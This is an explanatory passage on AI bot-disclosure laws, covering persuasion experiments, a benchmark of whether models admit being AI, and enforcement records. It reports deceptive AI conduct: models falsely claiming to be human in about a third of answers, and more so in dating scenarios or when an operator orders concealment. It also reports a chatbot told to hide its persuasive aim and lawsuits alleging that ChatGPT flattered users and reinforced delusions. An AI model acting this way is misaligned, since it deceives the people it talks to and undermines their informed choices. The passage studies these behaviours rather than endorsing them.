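The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes mixed results from early research on whether AI labels weaken persuasion. In one experiment, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But someone can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it, so experiments that measure people's views before and after are more informative.

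*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports on 1,601 Americans who read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

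Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that an AI label did not detectably change how much a chatbot persuaded people in live conversation. They instructed the chatbot to argue for one of 60 British policies using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It shifted support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner throughout identified it as AI. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

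The label read "AI-generated content", which is closer to a content label than to a bot notice. This probably mattered little, because nearly everyone knew what they were talking to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a notice has no effect on people who already know they are talking to a bot, but weaker evidence about people who don't.

In two experiments on conspiracy theories, researchers told some participants that the chatbot was a person, and the results conflict. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbot reduced belief equally well whether participants thought it was an AI or a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with beliefs about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants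 knew they were talking to AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, whom they considered more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The remaining participants may have been more trusting, although those excluded had similar beliefs at the start. The researchers suggest that people are more wary of AI on health than on a topic like the Kennedy assassination, or that wariness has grown since the earlier experiment. If wariness does depend on the topic, the same notice could matter on one subject and not another. The notice also had a drawback in this experiment, because it made a chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs.

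A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This roughly halved the shift in support, to 6.3 points. People argued back more in their minds and thought worse of the campaign's methods. Other warnings also seem to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a short general warning before the chat. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that people are harder to persuade after learning that a model may be politically biased.

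SB 1001's disclosure rule for election bots seems to protect voters little, because a campaign that discloses its bot probably keeps most of its influence. Telling voters what the bot is trying to do would protect them better. The European Union already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, though that regulation doesn't cover chatbots. An American state that required campaigns to publish their bots' instructions would be compelling far more speech than "I am a bot" and would need a stronger justification. Such a rule would also depend on operators telling the truth about their aims, which foreign influence operations would not do.

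It is also unclear why disclosing the aim worked for policies but not for books and funds. Perhaps people expect a shop or a bank to promote its own products but find an order to conceal a political aim sinister. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card contained both the aim and the order, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

These experiments are weaker evidence about bots that argue from invented experience. In the Reddit experiment, some accounts posed as people with painful histories. A bot label would have exposed those histories as false, so it might have weakened their comments much more than it weakens an argument built on facts.

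### Feeling close to a machine

A label has a more consistent effect on how people feel about the other party. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German university students and an unseen partner took turns answering increasingly personal questions for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real people or from an older Google model playing fictional students.

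When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real people, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. When the researchers told them their partner was AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close, though some closeness still developed. The researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance, so none of them responded to what a participant wrote. A chatbot that can respond might produce a stronger attachment.

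Replies to people in distress show a similar pattern. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly attributed each one to a person or an AI. Readers found the replies more empathetic when they thought a person had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but accurate labels removed the difference.

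A business that sells friendship, romance or comfort can gain by passing its bot off as human. A disclosure notice adds little in companion apps, because most users know they are talking to a bot. It would do more on a dating site, a peer support forum or a helpline that quietly replaced its volunteers with software. A law aimed at "companion chatbots" may miss all three if it defines that term narrowly, but a disclosure duty based on the interaction rather than the type of product would cover them.

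Kleinert and colleagues studied strangers' first 15 minutes together, so their results can't show whether a reminder weakens an attachment that has lasted for months. New York's three-hour rule is based on the assumption that it does.

### When someone asks

Some laws rely on the bot to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. *RealityTest* measured how often models do so. Its researchers first gave 784 people in 49 countries an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was AI. Only 31 percent of the messages asked directly. Others asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?") or requested something a bot couldn't do, such as a video call, and many didn't probe at all. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question might offend a real match.

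Utah requires ordinary businesses to disclose a bot only when a customer clearly asks. If people instructed to find out whether they are talking to a bot mostly don't ask directly, customers with only a vague suspicion will probably ask even less often. The rule therefore leaves out many of the people who are already wondering.

The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was AI. The table gives the estimated percentage of answers in which each model clearly admitted to being AI, in tests from the first half of 2026.

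| Developer | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92.3; Claude Opus 4.6: 66.0; Claude Sonnet 4: 51.5 | Not tested |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 85.6; o4-mini: 28.3; GPT-4o: 12.6 | GPT-Audio: 56.9; GPT-Audio-Mini: 48.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 55.2 | Not tested |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54.1; Mistral Large: 7.8 | Voxtral Small: 47.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 41.3 | Not tested |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 31.3; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30.5; Gemini 3 Flash: 22.7; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.8; Gemini 3 Flash: 12.9; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10.5 |
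| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1: 23.4; DeepSeek V3: 14.7 | Not tested |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 12.5 | Not tested |

Across the whole test, models falsely claimed to be human in 35 percent of answers and dodged the question in another 20 percent. They were least honest in dating scenarios, where honesty mattered most, admitting to being AI in only 17 percent of text answers, compared with 61 percent in companion scenarios. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a company learns little by testing its bot with a single phrasing.

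Operators can also tell a model to lie. When instructed "Never say you are AI", the best performers admitted it in only 3 to 27 percent of answers. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it in nearly 90 percent of answers when it had no role or instructions, but in less than 5 percent when given this instruction. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each model five blunt questions, 20 times apiece. None admitted to being AI.

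In California, such an instruction would be strong evidence that the operator intended to mislead people about the bot's identity, though that alone would not violate SB 1001. In Europe, a shop that gives the same instruction to a vendor's chatbot may escape Article 50(1), as it may if it hides the vendor's notice. The vendor could prevent this by building a chatbot that ignores the instruction whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human. That would be harder in role-playing games, where a user may ask a character the same question without wanting the story to stop.

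## Who has enforced these laws, and against whom

SB 1001 has been in force since July 2019, but nobody appears to have brought a case under it.

### SB 1001's record

Web searches turn up no public action under SB 1001 by California's attorney general or a local prosecutor, and no private lawsuit that relies on it. The searches don't cover court dockets, so they could miss a case filed in a county court and settled quietly. They could also miss an investigation that ended with a warning letter.

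When the Legislature considered expanding SB 1001 in 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explained what the law prohibited and how bots had spread since it passed, but cited no case brought under it either. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) and the office's other announcements that autumn describe several actions on AI but don't mention SB 1001. Attorney General Rob Bonta had issued two legal advisories, written to OpenAI about children, and warned 12 large AI companies of their legal responsibilities to young users.

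SB 1001 doesn't give individuals a right to sue, and ABTL thought a court was unlikely to infer one. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court considered a labour law that prohibited a practice without specifying who could sue over it. The court looked for signs that the Legislature had wanted to allow private lawsuits, and treated the legislative analysts' failure to mention them as strong evidence that it had not. The analysts who reviewed SB 1001 didn't mention private lawsuits either.

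A customer might get around this by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that violate another law. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* told advertisers that private citizens could seek injunctions and restitution for harm caused by bots. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* was more cautious, predicting only that plaintiffs "may try". That caution seems right, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice and cannot recover damages. Someone who bought leaky shoes from Megan could seek a refund, but she could do that under ordinary false advertising law without proving anything about Megan.

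Voters are in a worse position. ABTL doubted that someone misled by an election bot could prove that she relied on it or suffered a measurable loss. Public prosecutors may have trouble too, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices, which include a consultant's sale of bot campaigns but probably not the work of a volunteer or a foreign intelligence service. SB 1001 may therefore prohibit some uses of election bots without providing any penalty.

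### Why a prosecutor might not use it

The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation could add up to a large sum for a bot that talks to thousands of people. But that penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law, which allows the same amount for any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

Suppose Megan's shop falsely claims that its shoes are waterproof. A prosecutor can already seek that penalty by showing that the claim was likely to deceive the public. To win the same amount under SB 1001, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the shop meant to hide that Megan was a bot, and that it did so to deceive customers about the shoes.

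The law is harder still to enforce against anonymous accounts. In *People v. Robots*, Stricke (2020) examined how the law might be enforced and how the First Amendment limits the use of subpoenas to unmask unnamed defendants. He expected commercial cases to be most likely to succeed, and suggested that the Legislature add an explicit enforcement provision.

Bloomberg Law's *Negative Online Bot Reviews Push on the Edges of Defamation Law* describes the problem in a lawsuit over reviews that bots allegedly posted. The plaintiff must get account records from a website, which may fight the subpoena, and then connect the software to the person instructing it. A lawyer quoted in the article called this "a whole additional layer of subpoenas, investigation, evidence gathering." Most of this work is unnecessary when the bot is in a shop's own chat window, because the customer already knows whose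 website she is using.

The Legislature never planned for much enforcement. In 2018, a committee estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year.

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta has since planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for the department. But they will have many newer laws to enforce, including SB 53, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With limited staff, the department has little reason to start with SB 1001.

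### Fake people under ordinary deception law

Authorities have repeatedly taken action over fake people online without relying on a bot disclosure law. Most of the cases below ended in settlements, so the companies did not necessarily admit the conduct.

| Case | Alleged or established conduct | Legal basis | Sum | Was a disclosure law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating (FTC, 2014) | Computer-generated profiles sent romantic messages that members had to pay to answer | FTC Act; Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | $616,165 | No |
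| Ashley Madison (FTC and states, 2016) | Fake female profiles attracted paying men; the site also failed to protect members' data | FTC Act; state consumer laws | About $1.6 million | No |
| Devumi (New York, 2019) | The company sold fake followers and likes | State fraud and consumer laws | $50,000 | No |
| Devumi (FTC, 2019) | The same business | FTC Act | $2.5 million judgment, mostly suspended after payment of $250,000 | No |
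| NGL (FTC and Los Angeles District Attorney, 2024) | A messaging app sent users fake messages and sold subscriptions that promised to reveal the senders | Mainly the FTC Act, federal laws on subscriptions and children's data, and California consumer law | $5 million | No |
| Match (FTC, 2019 to 2025) | Match.com promoted messages from accounts it had flagged as probable frauds | FTC Act | $14 million, but for other claims | It would probably not have helped |
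| Replika (Italy, 2025) | The company processed personal data unlawfully and had inadequate age checks | EU data protection law | €5 million | No |

The JDI Dating case resembles the dating-site example, which SB 1001 fits well. New members with free accounts soon received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but they couldn't reply without paying. The FTC treated this as ordinary deception, so it did not have to define a bot or show how much of each account was automated.

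The NGL case matters most for judging SB 1001, because a California prosecutor helped bring it five years after the law took effect. The app let people receive anonymous messages and was popular with teenagers. According to the complaint, it sent users automated messages that appeared to come from people they knew, then offered a subscription for up to $9.99 a week that supposedly revealed who had written them. This was automated deception about identity, in California, to make a sale. General consumer law was enough to win $5 million. SB 1001 might not have applied, since the messages were anonymous and did not obviously come from an "automated online account".

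The FTC's case against Match shows a limit of general deception law. The agency alleged that Match.com told free users that someone was interested in them when the company had already flagged the sender as a likely fraudster. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed those claims under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The $14 million settlement in August 2025 resolved other claims, including one about how hard it was to cancel. SB 1001 would probably not have helped either, because it applies to whoever uses a bot, and Match had not created the accounts.

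The fake followers Devumi sold had helped inspire SB 1001, but New York settled its case against the company five months before the law took effect. The FTC alleged that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others about their own popularity, a theory that fits the business better than SB 1001 does.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, for using people's data without a valid legal basis, explaining that use poorly and failing to check ages properly. A bot notice would not have solved any of these problems.

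General deception law is less certain to cover a bot that tells the truth about everything except what it is. If the shoes are waterproof, the FTC would have to show that hiding Megan's identity was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. It has no well-known case on that point. The sales experiment in which disclosure cut purchases by about 80 percent would be useful evidence, but a company could reply that its own customers don't care. A disclosure law like Maine's adds most to prosecutors' existing powers in these cases, because it removes that argument.

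### State action against chatbot companies

State attorneys general have become much more active against chatbot companies since 2025, mostly under general consumer law. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot. Utah had a disclosure law for generative AI, but the suit relied on the state's consumer protection and privacy laws.

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and its founders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. Some of the chatbots were modelled on characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors.

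Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, which is less than California could seek under SB 1001. So a modest penalty per violation doesn't stop a state from suing when it can allege many violations and serious harm.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders.

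AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that these lawsuits rely on state consumer protection laws. The alleged deception concerns what ChatGPT does to its users, not whether they know it is a machine. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Arizona Attorney General's office accuses the company of misleading the state's residents about how safe ChatGPT is. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of pretending to be users' "fake friend", but people can become attached to ChatGPT while knowing it is a machine.

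Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also could not use their companion chatbot laws, which had not taken effect when the states sued. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for that state's law on 11 August, months before companies have to comply.

There is no widely known public enforcement action under the disclosure provisions of New York's companion law, Maine's chatbot law, Utah's AI law or SB 243. New York's governor wrote to AI companion companies when the state's law took effect to remind them of their duties, but the letter imposed no penalty. SB 243 had been in force for less than a year by December 2026, and investigations of this kind can easily take longer.

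A company may also run out of money before a state wins its case. Character Technologies has filed for bankruptcy, and in October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale of the business protect children and private chat records, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had begun investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit and had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do, but the attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. Binding conditions on the buyer may achieve more than a large penalty against a bankrupt company.

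The FTC has proceeded more slowly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and inform users and parents of the risks. The FTC can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could support later cases, but the inquiry itself imposes no penalties.

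### Counts from China, and four months in Europe

Chinese regulators report much larger enforcement numbers. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China said that in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts. In February 2026, after the labelling measures had taken effect, it reported that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content.

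The Chinese campaigns mainly concerned content, including false stories and impersonation, so these figures don't mean that China enforces a bot disclosure duty thousands of times more often than California does. Nor do the totals show how many people had mistaken a chatbot for a person. Chinese regulators can also tell platforms to delete posts and suspend accounts without first proving a case in court. The numbers are good evidence that regulators were active, but to find out whether labels have become more reliable, someone would need to check a random sample of AI-made posts before and after a campaign.

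In the European Union, Article 50 had applied for only four months by early December 2026, and no authority appears to have announced a fine under it. This is little evidence of how strictly authorities will enforce the duty, because they first have to receive complaints, obtain technical records and give companies a chance to respond. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka more than two years after first ordering the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

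### Federal attempts to override state laws

Valid federal law could also pre-empt, or override, state bot laws that conflict with it. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to limit state regulation of AI since 2025, but Congress has not enacted a general override.

The Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025. In November, a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt at a ban, in a defence bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department was due to identify such laws by 11 March 2026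 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The order could affect bot notices because it told the department to look for laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That brings back the constitutional argument over SB 1001 but doesn't change its strength. EPIC, whose director Alan Butler has opposed each federal move, is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by listing it as onerous.

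The task force's best-known case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the federal government asked to join the suit on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument did not concern telling people that they are dealing with AI, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on it.

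The FTC tried a different theory in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state laws that make companies alter their models' truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) proposed that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Even if the theory were sound, it would apply poorly to bot notices, because "I am a bot" adds a true statement without changing any other truthful output.

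A lawsuit over training data may be more important for disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI sued to block it in December 2025. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that xAI appealed. A ruling for xAI on compelled speech could encourage challenges to other disclosure duties. States would still have a strong reply, since a five-word notice reveals no trade secrets and concerns the conversation the customer is having.

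In Congress, the leading proposal has become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve general consumer law, protections for minors, and rules for the companies and people who use AI. SB 1001 and AB 1609 regulate companies and people that use bots, so both should survive.

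Companion laws are slightly more exposed to a federal override, because the company that operates a companion chatbot may also have developed the model. A developer could argue that a notice for adults is a form of risk transparency, but this seems weak, since users learn from the notice what they are talking to, not how dangerous it is. In November Trahan went further and proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that states could keep stronger protections. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a sweeping override less likely. As of December 2026, the state bot laws remain enforceable.

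### What so few cases can mean

The absence of SB 1001 cases could mean that companies are obeying the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes disclosure as standard practice for customer service bots. But a business that isn't trying to deceive customers can comply with SB 1001 without disclosing its bot, so few violations would not mean that most bots identify themselves.

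Researchers could measure this directly by opening chats with a random sample of shops and recording whether and when each bot said it was a bot. If customers in California saw notices more often than customers elsewhere, the law would probably be part of the reason. Shops that show the same notice everywhere would make the law's effect look smaller than it was, so older records of the same websites would help.

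Bots may also escape detection. The Assembly committee cites a study in which researchers easily created social media bots that the platforms neither detected nor removed. People who are fooled don't complain, so a low number of complaints doesn't mean that deception is rare. A better test would compare complaints with the companies' own records for a random sample of accounts. Platforms have those records, and the committee reports that Meta alone acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024. Platforms may be removing most deceptive bots themselves, which could leave prosecutors little to do, but neither Meta's figure nor the lack of lawsuits proves this.

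Lack of resources is another plausible but incomplete explanation. California has had the staff to sue Meta and TikTok over features it considers addictive, so the attorney general can take on large companies when the case seems important enough. The most useful evidence would be the number of SB 1001 complaints and investigations, and the reasons for closing them. A larger budget would help if prosecutors dropped promising cases because they had too few investigators, but it would change little if they closed cases because the bot's claims were true or because nobody could prove intent.

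The most likely explanation is that SB 1001 is too narrow to be worth using. Its requirements overlap so heavily with those of fraud that a prosecutor who can meet them can usually bring an easier claim. The NGL case suggests this, but it is only one example, and the missing investigation files could still support a different explanation.

A better comparison will be possible from January 2027, when AB 1609 takes effect. It will let the same prosecutors enforce a notice requirement that carries higher penalties and doesn't depend on intent or a false claim about a product. If they bring cases under AB 1609 while SB 1001 remains unused, SB 1001's narrow wording is probably the reason, though the higher penalties could explain some of the difference. If they bring none under either law, the more likely causes are compliance, poor detection or a shortage of staff. Only audits of actual conversations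 could show whether customers are being told they're talking to a bot.
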